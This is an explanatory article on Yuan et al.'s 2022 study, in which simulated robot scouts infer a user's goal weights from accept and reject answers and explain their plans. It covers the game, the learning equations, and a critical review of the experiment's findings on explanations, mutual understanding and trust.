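# In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment (Yuan et al., 2022)

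## The research question and the scouting game

A person who sends a robot on an errand usually wants several things from it, some more than others. A search robot should be both quick and thorough, but a faster search tends to be less thorough. In robotics, value alignment is the problem of getting a machine to make such trade-offs the way its user would. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan et al., 2022) presents a system that attempts this in both directions. A team of simulated robots infers what a person wants from that person's accept and reject answers, and the robots explain their plans so that the person can tell what they have inferred so far. "In situ" means that this happens during the task, over a few rounds of interaction and with no earlier training data from that person.

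The article appeared in *Science Robotics* on 13 July 2022. Luyao Yuan, Xiaofeng Gao and Zilong Zheng contributed equally, and their co-authors were Mark Edmonds, Ying Nian Wu, Federico Rossano, Hongjing Lu, Yixin Zhu and Song-Chun Zhu. The nine worked across computer science, statistics, psychology and cognitive science. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was the main funder, through its explainable AI programme. According to the article's closing statement, the group did most of the research at the University of California's Los Angeles and San Diego campuses. Some of the later analysis and writing took place while Zheng and the two Zhus were at Peking University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* gives a slightly different account of the credit, presenting the system as the work of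 a team led by Song-Chun Zhu of Peking University.

### Two fields, each with half of the conversation

Yuan and colleagues start from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. By 2022 two lines of research were relevant to this problem, but they thought each covered only one direction of the exchange between person and machine.

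Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function (the numerical statement of what counts as success) that would explain a person's behaviour. It usually learns offline, from recorded demonstrations by an expert whom the algorithm assumes to act at least roughly optimally. Yuan and colleagues object that such recordings can be expensive or impossible to get in military and medical settings, and that a method that needs many of them cannot learn a user's wishes during a task.

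Explainable AI is the study of how to make a system's decisions intelligible to the people who use it. Yuan et al. object that the information flows mostly one way, from machine to person. A user's reactions may change how the system words its explanations, but they rarely change what it decides. In the BIGAI article, Yixin Zhu calls this the "passive machine–active user" arrangement, because the user has to keep checking on a machine that doesn't adjust to the user's conclusions. Zhu's example is a smart speaker that repeats an error after someone has corrected it.

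The gap is real, though it looks widest when compared with textbook inverse reinforcement learning. Interactive learning from people already existed before 2022. Yuan and colleagues cite TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone published in 2009 for shaping an agent's behaviour through live human reinforcement, and theorists had already described assistance games, in which a robot learns its partner's goals while the two act together. Yuan and colleagues claim only that existing explainable systems "seldom" work in both directions. They combined learning and explaining in a single loop and tested it on people.

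Yuan et al. gave the robots a limited theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and goals to someone else and interpret their behaviour accordingly. The robots model what the user wants, and they also model the user as someone who is trying to teach them, which lets them infer more from each answer than it literally states. The design assumes that if the robots explain themselves well, the user can see where the robots have gone wrong and answer more usefully, which in turn improves the robots' model of the user.

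### The board, the goals and the score

The group tested this in a browser game, which let people take part online during the COVID-19 pandemic. The robots exist only inside the game. An earlier *Science Robotics* paper from the same team used a physical system, and Gao told an interviewer that physical robots were a next step for this work.

In the Scout Exploration Game one human player, the user, works with three robot scouts. The board is a map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts start from a base in the bottom right corner and have to find a safe route to a destination in the top left. A tile stays hidden until a scout comes close enough to observe it, and since observation is probabilistic the scouts keep a running belief about the map. On the way they can pursue four goals:

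- saving time on the journey;
- investigating suspicious devices, which form loops joined by wires and may be bombs;
- exploring tiles;
- collecting resources, which appear as gold bricks.

All four are worth something, but they compete. A detour to pick up gold costs time. How much each goal matters is set by four percentages that sum to 100, and this set of weights is what the authors call the value function. The game keeps a separate score for each goal, and the overall score, according to Gao (2022), in *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*, is their weighted sum:

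overall score = (time weight × time score) + (device weight × device score) + (exploration weight × exploration score) + (resource weight × resource score)

The best route depends on how the goals are weighted, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a direct route scores 0.9 for time, 0.2 for devices, 0.3 for exploration and 0.1 for resources, while a wandering one scores 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. With 70% of the weight on time and 10% on each other goal, the direct route wins by 0.69 to 0.49. If resources get the 70% instead, the wandering route wins by 0.73 to 0.21. Only the weights changed, so a scout that knew the terrain perfectly could still choose badly if it had the wrong weights.

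The researchers wrote seven value functions. Four have one dominant goal, two have a pair of equally important goals, and the last gives weight to every goal except resources. Each participant received one at random as the mission for the game and could not change it. The scouts don't have this list, so they start by giving each goal a weight of 25% and adjust from there. Searching a continuous range of weights is much harder than picking one of seven known options.

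Because the experimenters assigned the weights, they could compare the machine's guess with a correct answer, which studies of human preferences usually lack. But this also meant that the study did not involve the participants' own values. A participant who cared nothing for gold bricks might still have to get the scouts to collect them. "Values" here means the relative importance of four goals in a game, as shown on a panel on the screen, rather than moral convictions or personal priorities, which people may hold vaguely or revise as they go.

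### Who knows what

Each side starts with information that the other needs. The user knows the value function but cannot explore the map or move a scout. The scouts explore the map and show what they find on a processed map on the user's screen, but they do not know the user's value function. They have no values of their own, as Yuan (2022) notes in *Communicative Learning*, the first author's doctoral dissertation, and they act on their current estimate of the user's weights.

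Users could simply type in the four percentages. Yuan et al. rule this out, arguing that human needs are too varied to program in advance and that people and machines represent goals differently, which makes a value function hard to hand over. This fairly describes many real jobs, but it is less true of the game, where the value function is already four numbers on the user's screen. The interface even has four sliders for entering weights, but participants use them only to report what they think the scouts' estimates are, and the scouts never receive the result. The game deliberately limits users to yes and no answers to represent situations in which they could not easily put their wishes into figures. It can therefore test whether robots recover the weights from those answers, but not whether this works better than asking users for the weights.

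### One round of play

Gao's dissertation sets out the game loop in pseudocode, and together with the published timeline it gives this sequence for a round:

1. The scouts observe nearby tiles and revise their beliefs about the map.
2. They plan under their current estimate of the user's weights and show the user three proposals, one path per scout. Some participants see the proposals alone, and others also get a brief or a full explanation.
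3. The user accepts or rejects each proposal, which makes eight possible combinations of answers.
4. The user rates how satisfying the proposals and explanations were, and the system uses the rating to choose the form of later explanations. In some rounds the user also answers questions that serve only the researchers' analysis.
5. The scouts revise their estimate of the weights in the light of the answers, plan again and move.

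If the user accepts a scout's path, the scout follows it as far as it can, though an unexpected obstacle on the partly explored map may interrupt it. If the user rejects the path, the scout replans using the revised estimate and carries out the new plan without asking for approval again.

The limit of one set of proposals per round is important because it keeps the user from choosing the scouts' paths for them. If the scouts kept making proposals until the user was content, the user could reject every path until the desired one turned up, and good play would reveal little about whether the scouts had learned anything. With the limit, the user can get better paths only by giving answers from which the scouts can learn the weights, and the scouts have to turn what they learn into plans on their own.

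The scouts also make proposals only when necessary rather than at every step. Games in the experiment averaged about 16 rounds, so at three answers a round, the scouts had to estimate the weights from fewer than 50 accept or reject decisions.

Yuan and colleagues stress how complex the game is. They count about 4,096 joint options for the scouts at each step and an average plan of 35 steps, which gives a game tree of roughly 10^126 possible sequences, compared with 10^123 for chess. The user has eight possible replies in each of about 18 rounds, which gives about 10^16 sequences. A person therefore could not check every plan by hand, and the scouts' planner has to search a reduced set of candidate routes. The size of the game tree is much weaker evidence of how hard the values are to learn. The user's values are four weights that sum to 100, so the scouts have only three unknown numbers to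 estimate.

### Three sets of weights that should converge

The game involves three sets of weights at any moment. Yuan and colleagues write V for a value function, with U for the user and M for the machine.

| Set of weights | Symbol | Held by | Over the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value: the weights assigned to the user | V_U | User | Fixed |
| Scouts' estimate: their guess at the true value | V_UinM | Scouts, who share one estimate | Changes with the user's answers |
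| User's estimate: the user's guess at what the scouts currently believe | V_MinU | User | Changes with the scouts' proposals and explanations |

In bidirectional value alignment, the scouts' estimate should approach the user's true value, and the user's estimate should approach the scouts' estimate. If both happen, both estimates end up at the true value, which stays fixed throughout. On the human side, only the user's idea of what the scouts think changes, so "bidirectional" does not mean that the user moves towards the scouts' priorities.

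That makes the user's task unusual, because what the user has to track keeps changing. Early in the game the scouts have the weights wrong, and a user who understands the scouts well should know in which direction. If the mission puts most of its weight on investigating suspicious devices but all three proposed paths pass them by, an attentive user can infer that the scouts have set that weight too low and answer accordingly. The second distance is then small although the first is still large, and the user is in a good position to correct the scouts.

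The scouts may also have the weights nearly right while the user, who sees only a few lines on a map, believes that they are chasing gold. The user might then reject good paths to fix a mistake that no longer exists, or distrust a team that deserves trust. Measuring only the scouts' accuracy would miss this at first. So the researchers recorded the scouts' estimate throughout the game and, every second round, asked participants to set the four sliders to what they thought the scouts believed.

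## How the robots learn from accept and reject answers

In every round, the scouts use their estimate of the user's weights to plan their proposals, then refine that estimate after the user answers.

### Planning with an average

The scouts judge a plan by simulating how the game would end if they followed it. They don't know what lies on the hidden tiles, so they draw several possible maps from their current beliefs, run the plan on each and average the results to get an expected outcome for each of the four goals. They combine these outcomes in the same way as the overall score, but with their own estimate of the weights, and pick the candidate plan with the highest total.

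The scouts only have to keep track of the mean of the weights that the user might have. Averaging the total over all of those weights gives the same result as multiplying the mean weights by the mean outcomes, because the total is linear in the weights and Yuan and colleagues treat beliefs about the map and beliefs about the user as independent.

Planning with the mean takes little compute, but it ignores how unsure the scouts are. Suppose the scouts thought it equally likely that the user cared only about time or only about gold. They would plan as if they were certain that the user cared equally about both, and might choose a compromise that suits neither kind of user.

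### The best plan or the best question

The scouts propose the plan they currently rate best, using the same calculation as for their moves but with the estimate from the previous time step. A learner that can choose its own questions usually asks the one it expects to learn most from, but the scouts don't choose their proposals that way.

Yuan and colleagues have the scouts make the proposal they rate highest, rather than the most informative one, because users also learn about the scouts from each proposal. The most informative proposal tends to be the one the scouts are least sure about. A user who saw a string of such proposals could easily conclude that the scouts were unreliable, and would misunderstand what they had inferred. If the scouts propose what they rate highest, a bad proposal at least shows the user which weight is wrong.

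A robot may not have to choose between learning quickly and showing people what it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) examined the same trade-off with robots that ask questions to learn a person's reward function. In online studies, 50 participants could tell from the questions alone what the robot did and did not know. Robots that chose questions only to show what they knew learned as slowly as robots that asked at random. But robots that also chose questions for the information they would gain learned as fast as those that sought only information, and still showed people what they had learned. The scouts' rule differs from asking questions only to show what they know, so the slow result doesn't carry over directly. A balanced rule might still have served the scouts better, but the 2022 experiment can't show whether it would have, because all its scouts followed the same policy.

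### What an answer literally means

The level-1 rule starts from a simple thought: a user is more likely to accept a path that serves the goals with high weights. To make this precise, the scouts compare the plans that include a proposed path with the plans that leave it out. Let D be the difference in outcomes between the two, with one number per goal. A positive number for time means that including the path saves time. Let w be the scouts' estimate of the weights (V_UinM in the earlier notation), and w·D the sum of the four differences, each multiplied by its weight. The scouts assume that the user accepts with probability

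p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b1 w·D))

If including the path makes no difference overall, the probability p that the user accepts is one half. The constant b1 sets how strongly a difference affects the user's answer. When b1 is zero, the user accepts or rejects at random with equal probability. When it is very high, the user almost always accepts an improvement and rejects anything worse.

The published formula adds up the outcomes of the plans on each side instead of averaging them, which is odd because a path that appears in only a few candidate plans would start at a disadvantage unless the group corrected for this elsewhere.

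The scouts then ask which weights would have made the user's actual answer more likely, and take a small step towards them. This is maximum likelihood estimation by gradient ascent. The derivative of log p with respect to w is b1(1 − p)D, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −b1 p D. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, the rule is:

- after an acceptance, add η b1 (1 − p) D to the weights;
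- after a rejection, subtract η b1 p D from them.

With three proposals, the scouts add up the steps from each. An acceptance raises the weights of the goals the path served well and lowers those it served badly, and a rejection does the reverse. How far the weights move depends on how surprising the answer was. If the scouts were 90% sure of a yes, a yes moves the weights by a tenth of η b1 D, while a no moves them by nine tenths. Since the scouts propose what looks best under their own estimate, they should normally expect a yes, so they will tend to learn more from rejections.

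After the step, the four numbers may no longer be valid weights, so the scouts project them back by replacing them with nearby non-negative values that sum to 1. If a path is better than the alternatives by the same amount on all four goals, accepting it raises all four weights equally, and the projection cancels the change. The scouts therefore learn about the user's priorities only from paths that involve a trade-off between goals.

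### What an answer means as a piece of teaching

People often convey more than their words literally state, and listeners work out the rest through what linguists call pragmatic inference. Yuan and colleagues give the example of someone who likes "warm" coffee. Listeners infer that the person doesn't mean hot coffee, because the speaker could have said "hot" but didn't. The scouts reason the same way about the eight possible combinations of answers. They assume that a helpful user picked this combination over the seven others, presumably because it would teach them most.

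To use this, the scouts need a model of the user as a teacher. Suppose that the user knows the true weights w* and also knows how a level-1 scout would react to each combination. Write g(m) for the level-1 gradient that follows from a combination m, so that the scout's weights would move to w + η g(m). The user prefers combinations that bring the scout close to the truth:

q(m) is proportional to exp(−b2 ‖w + η g(m) − w*‖²)

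The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights, and the probabilities of all eight combinations sum to 1. The constant b2 plays the same role as b1. The user picks combinations at random when b2 is zero and nearly always picks the most helpful one when b2 is high.

Yuan derives the update in the dissertation by asking which true weights would make the received answer likely on both counts, as a judgement of the proposals and as a teaching choice. This means maximising log p + log q, where p now covers all three answers. The first part gives the level-1 gradient again. For the second part, the derivative of log q with respect to the true weights is

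2 b2 [(w + η g(m) − w*) − the average of (w + η g(m′) − w*) over all combinations m′]

where the average uses the probabilities q. Both w and w* are the same in every combination, so they cancel, which leaves 2 b2 η [g(m) − E g], with E g for the average gradient. Multiplying everything by the learning rate gives the full rule:

new w = w + η g(m) + 2 b2 η² [g(m) − E g]

An intermediate line in the dissertation drops a minus sign in the exponent, but the result is right.

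The true weights no longer appear in the bracket, but the scouts still need them to compute the probabilities q used in the average. Since the scouts don't know the true weights, they first carry out the level-1 update, use its result in place of the true weights, and then take the extra step.

The stand-in for the user's true weights is reasonable, but it means the scouts can never conclude that the user chose badly. By construction, the user's actual answer lands exactly on the stand-in, so the scouts always treat it as the best possible teaching. If someone clicks the wrong button, the level-1 step moves the weights in the wrong direction and the extra step pushes them further the same way.

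### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, the scouts start with a weight of 0.25 on each goal and make one proposal, a fast path that neglects the other three goals. Its D is (0.8, −0.4, −0.2, −0.2) for time, devices, exploration and resources. Let b1 = 1, η = 0.2 and b2 = 10.

With equal weights, w·D is zero and p is 0.5. If the user accepts, the level-1 step is 0.2 × 0.5 × D, or (0.08, −0.04, −0.02, −0.02). For the extra step, the scouts compare this result with the result of a rejection. The two differ by 0.2 × D, which has a squared length of 0.0352, so a rejection has a relative likelihood of exp(−0.352), about 0.70, against 1 for the acceptance. That makes q about 0.587 for accepting and 0.413 for rejecting. The extra step is 2 × 10 × 0.04 × 0.413 × D, or about 0.33 D, more than three times as long as the level-1 step.

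| | Time | Devices | Exploration | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepted, level 1 only | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Accepted, with the level-2 term | 0.594 | 0.078 | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| Rejected, level 1 only | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Rejected, with the level-2 term | 0 | 0.391 | 0.305 | 0.305 |

In the last row, the raw result for time was −0.094, so the row shows the nearest valid weights. With these settings, a single "no" lowers the scouts' weight for time to zero, meaning they treat time as if it didn't matter at all. Later answers can raise the weight again, but the example shows how much the result depends on the constants. The article's main text gives no values for b1, b2 or the learning rate, so it's unclear how much a single answer changed the real scouts' weights.

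With one proposal, the extra step always points the same way as the level-1 step. The user could only have said yes or no, and the two gradients differ by exactly b1 D, so comparing them can only yield more of D. Someone could get much the same effect from a level-1 scout by raising its learning rate. (Nor does the step keep growing with b2. At b2 = 100 it is shorter than at b2 = 10, because a near-perfect teacher was almost certain to give the answer that the scouts now take to be right, and an answer that was certain adds nothing.)

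With three proposals, level 1 and the extra step can weight the answers differently. Level 1 weights each proposal's D in proportion to how surprising the answer was as a judgement of the path, while the extra step weights it in proportion to how surprising the answer was as a teaching choice. Suppose a second scout proposes a path with D = (0, 0, 0.3, −0.3), the third path makes no difference to any goal, and the user accepts all three. At level 1, the first two proposals both get a factor of 0.5. In the extra step, the first gets 0.413 and the second 0.482, which tilts the result slightly towards exploration. At b2 = 100, these factors become 0.029 and 0.327, so the extra step depends mostly on the second path.

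The reasoning is that a wrong answer about the first path would have badly misled the scouts, so a careful teacher would rarely give one. The answer about the second path mattered less and was harder to predict. Real people may not take more care with the answers that matter more.

### Earlier tests of the idea

The extra term comes from a general learning method in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). In that method, the teacher knows the right parameters of a model. At each step, the teacher sees a random batch of examples and picks the one that should bring the learner closest to those parameters. A teacher-aware learner learns from the chosen example, as an ordinary learner does, but also compares it with the examples the teacher passed over. For the scouts, Yuan et al. (2022) kept this structure and replaced the examples with accept and reject answers.

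The 2021 simulations covered regression, image classification, simplifying equations and learning rewards on maps of 8 by 8 tiles. The teacher-aware and ordinary learners had the same helpful teacher, batches of 20 examples and up to 2,000 steps, and the group repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. The teacher-aware learner had converged by the end, while the ordinary learner had made only limited progress on most tasks. A helpful teacher alone brought a modest gain over random examples, so most of the benefit came from the learner taking into account that a teacher had chosen the examples. The teacher-aware learner still had an advantage when it saw only one of the rejected examples. It also coped with a teacher that chose the least useful examples, provided that it was set up to expect this and reversed the sign of the constant that corresponds to b2.

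These were linear models, and for images the teacher taught only the last layer of a network. The results are now mainly of historical interest, as a demonstration that the mechanism works when the learner's assumptions about the teacher are roughly correct.

The paper also proves a weaker result than the abstract's phrase "provably faster" suggests. Under certain conditions, including that the chosen example really is more useful than the runner-up, the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress as the ordinary one. The proof works by making a constant in the teacher model so large that the extra correction shrinks towards zero. The evidence for a large speed-up comes from the simulations.

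The study with human teachers is closer to the scouts' situation. Twenty university students, ten women and ten men, taught reward maps of 5 by 5 tiles, each good, bad or neutral. The maps were smaller than those in the simulations to make the task manageable. At every step the student saw ten arrows on randomly chosen tiles, each showing which way to go, and picked the one that would help the learner most. Every student taught both kinds of learner on all five maps, in random order and from the same starting point.

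In 2021, Yuan and colleagues measured how far the learned rewards were from the true ones, how far the learner's behaviour was from optimal behaviour under the true rewards, and how much reward the learner collected afterwards. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better on all three measures (p < 0.01 in paired t-tests). It did worse with human teachers than with the machine teacher, which is unsurprising, since its model of teaching described the machine. When the group replaced the human teachers with one that picked arrows at random, the advantage disappeared and the results varied much more, because the learner treated random choices as intentional.

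This is decent evidence that people choose examples helpfully and that a machine can use this, even with a crude model of how they choose. But the students had an easier job than the scouts' users. They could see the learner's current rewards and most likely moves throughout, and they had a warm-up to learn how it updated. They also chose one example out of ten, whereas the scouts' users can only accept or reject paths that the scouts selected. The later experiment had no group with level-1 scouts, so it doesn't show whether the extra term helps the scouts.

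### What the scouts take for granted

The model represents the user's satisfaction as a weighted sum of known goals. It can't represent a user who wants some gold but doesn't care about getting more, or one who cares about exploring only if time remains. This is harmless in the game because the designers defined the score as a weighted sum. Yuan and colleagues say the method would extend to nonlinear values with a different planning formula and gradient, and they expect the core of the algorithm to stay the same, but they don't test this.

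At level 1 the scouts also assume that the user judges each path separately. A real user might accept one scout's detour to a suspicious device and reject another's because one detour is enough. The scouts would infer from the rejection that devices matter less. The level-2 term treats the three answers as one joint choice, but it doesn't correct this mistake because it builds on level-1 gradients that contain it.

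The model assumes that the user wants to help and, most demandingly, that they know how a level-1 scout would update after each of the eight combinations. The update depends on the scouts' current weights, which the user can only estimate. Nobody will do this calculation in their head, and the model allows for error through b2, but a user who badly misjudges those weights will err systematically.

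Even an ideal user of this kind would be slightly wrong about the scouts, because the user in the model expects level-1 scouts and the real ones also apply the level-2 term. The levels could continue indefinitely, with users who anticipate level-2 scouts and scouts who anticipate those users. Yuan and colleagues stop here because they think this is about as much as people can manage. They also use the same user model for everyone, though they suggest the scouts could fit one to each person over several games. Later experiments by other groups give some reason to doubt that people teach as the model assumes.

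## The experiment on explanations, mutual understanding and trust

The learning rule works best if users know what the scouts currently believe, and users can only learn that from what the scouts show them. Yuan and colleagues therefore tested how much the scouts should explain. They randomly assigned students to three versions of the game, which used the same planner and learning rule and differed only in the messages that came with the proposals.

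The proposal-only group saw each path on the map with a bare caption, such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory." The brief-explanation group got the same caption plus one reason in the path's favour, such as that it was "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time". The full-explanation group got all of this plus a panel that covered drawbacks as well as benefits and described how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing. In one example, a scout "wants to save more time at the cost of map exploration and resource collection".

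### How the system words an explanation

The planner supplies the content of an explanation, which is what the scouts have observed and their current estimate of the user's weights. A separate component picks a template and fills it in. For example, some templates name a target, and others are counterfactual, meaning they describe what would happen otherwise.

The system chooses the explanation template that best fits the user's taste, which it estimates from the user's satisfaction ratings with a hidden Markov model. The model treats this taste as something that can't be observed directly and may change during the game.

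The templates also have shortened forms for messages that would otherwise become repetitive. Yuan and colleagues call these "ritualized", a term from research on apes. Many chimpanzees come to raise an arm in a stylised way to signal that they are about to start a play fight by hitting a companion, so part of the action stands for the whole. People also tend to shorten what they have already told someone.

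Two users in the same group could therefore see different wording. Both explanation groups had this tailoring, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

### Who took part, and who dropped out

The participants were psychology students at the University of California's San Diego and Los Angeles campuses, who received course credit. They read and watched an introduction to the game and then took a multiple-choice test on its rules and interface. The researchers excluded anyone who failed twice or took more than 20 minutes to reach the game. Of the remaining 167, they later removed 19 for failing attention checks and 13 as outliers.

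| | Proposal only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the entry test | 56 | 53 | 58 |
| Also passed the attention checks | 49 | 47 | 52 |
| Remained after outlier removal | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time (minutes) | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The attention checks removed six or seven people from each group, which is no cause for concern. The outlier rule is more of a problem because it excluded people based on the outcome itself. The researchers dropped anyone whose alignment result, at any stage of the game, fell outside the range of the middle half of results by more than one and a half times the width of that range. A participant whose scouts learned unusually badly could therefore be excluded from the analysis of how well scouts learn.

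Removing extreme results narrows the spread within each group, which makes differences between groups look more reliable. The rule also affected the groups unevenly, removing seven people who received full explanations, four who received only proposals and two who received brief explanations. The article's main text gives only the filtered results, but the researchers published their data as *Dataset from: In-situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), so others could redo the comparison if the files include the people who were left out.

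### Scoring a ranking of four goals

To compare two sets of weights, Yuan and colleagues ranked the four goals by weight in each set and calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings. Four goals make six pairs (time and devices, time and exploration, and so on). For each pair, one checks whether both rankings put the same goal first. If there are no ties,

Kendall's tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

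Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random guessing averages 0. A score of 0 means that half of the pairs are in the right order. A single game can only score −1, −2/3, −1/3, 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so figures such as 0.2 must be averages over many games.

The measure doesn't account for the size of the weights. Scouts that put 26% on time and slightly less on everything else could get a perfect score while planning almost as if all the goals mattered equally. The measure also gives the same credit for ordering the two least important goals correctly as for ordering the top two, although a mistake in the top two would usually harm a plan more.

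### How well the scouts learned

The scouts reached a Kendall's tau of about 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Their ranking improved over the game in all three groups, but the gain was much less clear with proposals only (t(44) = 2.850, p = 0.007) than with brief explanations (t(44) = 10.148) or full ones (t(44) = 11.452, both p < 0.001).

The groups already differed a quarter of the way through, after roughly four rounds or a dozen answers. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread inside them, gave F(2,132) = 19.086 then and 11.622 at the end (both p < 0.001). These figures imply that the type of message accounted for about 22% of the variation in the scouts' accuracy early on and 15% at the end. This effect is substantial and probably doesn't depend on the 13 missing outliers.

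Since the learning rule was the same everywhere, the explanations can only have helped the scouts by changing what people answered. This is the best-supported finding of the experiment. The scouts did not get a better algorithm or any extra input, but people who knew why a scout had proposed a path gave answers from which the same algorithm learned more. (The effect may have fed on itself, because a better estimate also leads to different proposals in the next round.)

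*Learning How and Why* (Edmonds, 2021) reports a similar result from an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, with 35 participants. The scouts' weights came closer to the true ones when the scouts explained themselves than when they only made proposals. That version measured the distance between the two sets of weights directly, so its result doesn't depend on rankings.

It is harder to say how good the scouts became in absolute terms. According to Yuan and colleagues, the scouts in all three groups correctly ranked "at least 60% of goals' importance" by the first quarter of the game. This makes more sense as a share of pairs than of goals, because 60% of four goals would be 2.4, whereas a Kendall's tau of 0.2 without ties means that 60% of the pairs are in the right order. Scouts without explanations therefore had on average 3.6 of the six pairs right, where guessing would give 3.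 Scouts with brief explanations had 4.2 right and those with full ones 4.5, which is clearly better, but even with full explanations a quarter of the pairs were still in the wrong order.

Yuan and colleagues say the scouts' accuracy converged by the 25% mark, and count this as evidence of fast learning. It also means the scouts gained little from the remaining three quarters of the game, although their ranking was still partly wrong.

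Ties may explain some of this. At least two of the seven missions give two goals equal importance by design. A mission with one dominant goal might contain three tied pairs, if the other goals share the rest of the weight equally. The simplest version of Kendall's tau counts a tied pair as zero, so even scouts with a perfect understanding could score no more than 0.5 in such a mission. A common correction for ties would raise that limit to about 0.71, or higher if the scouts' own weights were tied in the same places. The scouts also start with 25% on every goal, so their initial weights don't rank the goals.

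The researchers do not explain in the main text how they handled any of these cases. The comparison between groups should still be valid because people received their missions at random, but the conversion into percentages of pairs is only approximate.

### Why more detail did not help the scouts

Yuan and colleagues found no difference in the scouts' accuracy between brief and full explanations, and they offer two possible reasons. Users may have been too busy reading the map and following messages from three scouts to take in the extra detail. Or the detail may not have helped them answer, because each round has only eight possible combinations of yes and no, and a user may be able to find the best one with a limited understanding of what the scouts believe.

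The second reason seems more convincing. Users can already see the true weights on the screen and, in the brief message, the goal a path serves best. A user whose mission is mostly about time can accept the paths that save time and reject the others, without working out what the scouts think or how they learn. A list of the path's disadvantages adds little. It's also possible that full explanations helped a little but 45 people per group were too few to show it.

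### What users understood about the scouts

The other half of the experiment measured the user's estimate. Participants reported it with the four sliders, and the researchers scored it against the scouts' estimate at the time.

People who saw only proposals did not get better at working out what the scouts were after, even over around 15 rounds (t(38) = 0.286, p = 0.776). Those who also got brief explanations improved (t(44) = 3.272, p = 0.002), as did those who got full ones (t(39) = 2.810, p = 0.007). Accuracy levelled off halfway through the game in the full-explanation group and three quarters of the way through in the brief-explanation group.

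This result suggests that the scouts' proposals alone did not show users what the scouts had inferred, although the rule that scouts propose the plan they rate highest was meant to do so.

From the halfway point of the game, people given full explanations were more accurate than people given none. The evidence for this is strong (t(88) = 4.291 at 50% of the game, t(88) = 4.511 at 75% and t(84) = 5.088 at the end, all p < 0.001), and the final gap was about 1.1 standard deviations. Full explanations beat brief ones by about half a standard deviation, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.019, 0.030 and 0.031 at the same three stages). None of these three results would pass a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests and would require p < 0.017 here. The correction is strict for repeated measurements of the same people,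 so the difference may well be real, but removing a few outliers could also create a result like this. Brief explanations beat proposals without explanations only at the end of the game (p = 0.026), so the same caution applies to that result.

Playing time also complicates the comparison, because people with full explanations took about two minutes per round, against 1.4 minutes in the other two groups. They may have understood the scouts better because of what the explanations contained, or because they spent longer thinking about the game. A control group with equally long but uninformative messages could have separated these two causes. Time is not a plausible explanation for the scouts' learning, though, because scouts in the brief-explanation group did much better than those in the proposal-only group, even though the brief-explanation group played for less than two minutes longer.

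The sliders were also named after the same four goals that the explanations mentioned. Someone who has just read that a scout wants to save time at the expense of exploration and resources can move the time slider up and the other two down. That is successful communication, and it might be all a commander in the field needs. It is weaker evidence that users understood the scouts well enough to apply that understanding elsewhere, for instance to predict what a scout would do on a new part of the map. In the earlier version that Edmonds describes, some participants had to predict which goal each scout would pursue next, but the published experiment asked only about the weights.

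### Did understanding the scouts lead to better answers?

The system's design relies on explanations making users better informed, better-informed users giving better answers, and better answers improving the system's learning. The experiment supports the first and last of these steps better than the middle one.

One reason for doubt is that the scouts' accuracy differed between groups by the first quarter of the game, while the reported differences in users' accuracy about the scouts begin only at the halfway mark. If users gave better answers because they knew the scouts' weights, users' accuracy should have differed first. Another is that full explanations seem to have given users a better idea of those weights than brief ones did, without any detectable benefit to the scouts.

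Neither point is decisive, because moving sliders is a noisy way to report a belief, and early in the game the scouts' weights may have been too close for anyone to rank. Still, the simpler account fits the results at least as well: users learned from the explanations what each path was good for, and this was enough for them to give a sensible yes or no.

### Trust did not change

Every five rounds, participants said how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts' actions were to cause harm. Yuan and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups. The main text gives no test statistics for these comparisons, so it's unclear how large a difference the study could have missed.

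They suggest that trust depends on a robot's social intelligence as well as its performance, and that one short game may not be enough to change how people see its social intelligence. They also point out that the scouts always reach the destination and rarely make a disastrous mistake. With so little at stake, users may have trusted them anyway.

Users in the proposal-only group did not trust their scouts measurably less, even though those scouts had learned far less about what the users wanted. This could be a problem, because trust would ideally fall when a robot has the wrong priorities.

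The same group had found an effect on trust in its 2019 study, *A Tale of Two Explanations*, which Edmonds also covers. People wearing a glove with 26 force sensors taught a physical robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. Five groups of participants then watched videos of the robot. One group saw only the video, and the other four also saw either the robot's sequence of planned actions, a display of the forces on its gripper, both, or a text explanation. Participants rated their trust after two demonstrations, then predicted the robot's next actions without the explanations. The group shown both the actions and the forces trusted the robot most and predicted its actions most accurately. The text group trusted the robot about as much as the group that saw only the video.

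The scouts explained themselves in text, so the two studies may agree more than they appear to. But the studies differ in too many ways to be sure that text is the reason. The 2019 participants watched a robot instead of working with one, and they saw it do something it might have failed at. Their prediction test was also a stricter check of understanding than the sliders, because they could not answer by repeating what was on the screen.

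### Comparisons that the experiment left out

The experiment had no group of level-1 scouts, which might have learned just as well by taking each answer literally. It also had no group whose scouts explained themselves but never learned, which would have represented the one-way explainable AI that Yuan and colleagues wanted to improve on. The experiment therefore shows that explanations are a useful addition to a robot that learns, but not whether users understand a robot better, or trust it more, when it responds to what they tell it. The second group would have been useful for that comparison, though not for showing that learning improves the scouts' estimate, since scouts that never learned would have stayed at 25% for each goal.

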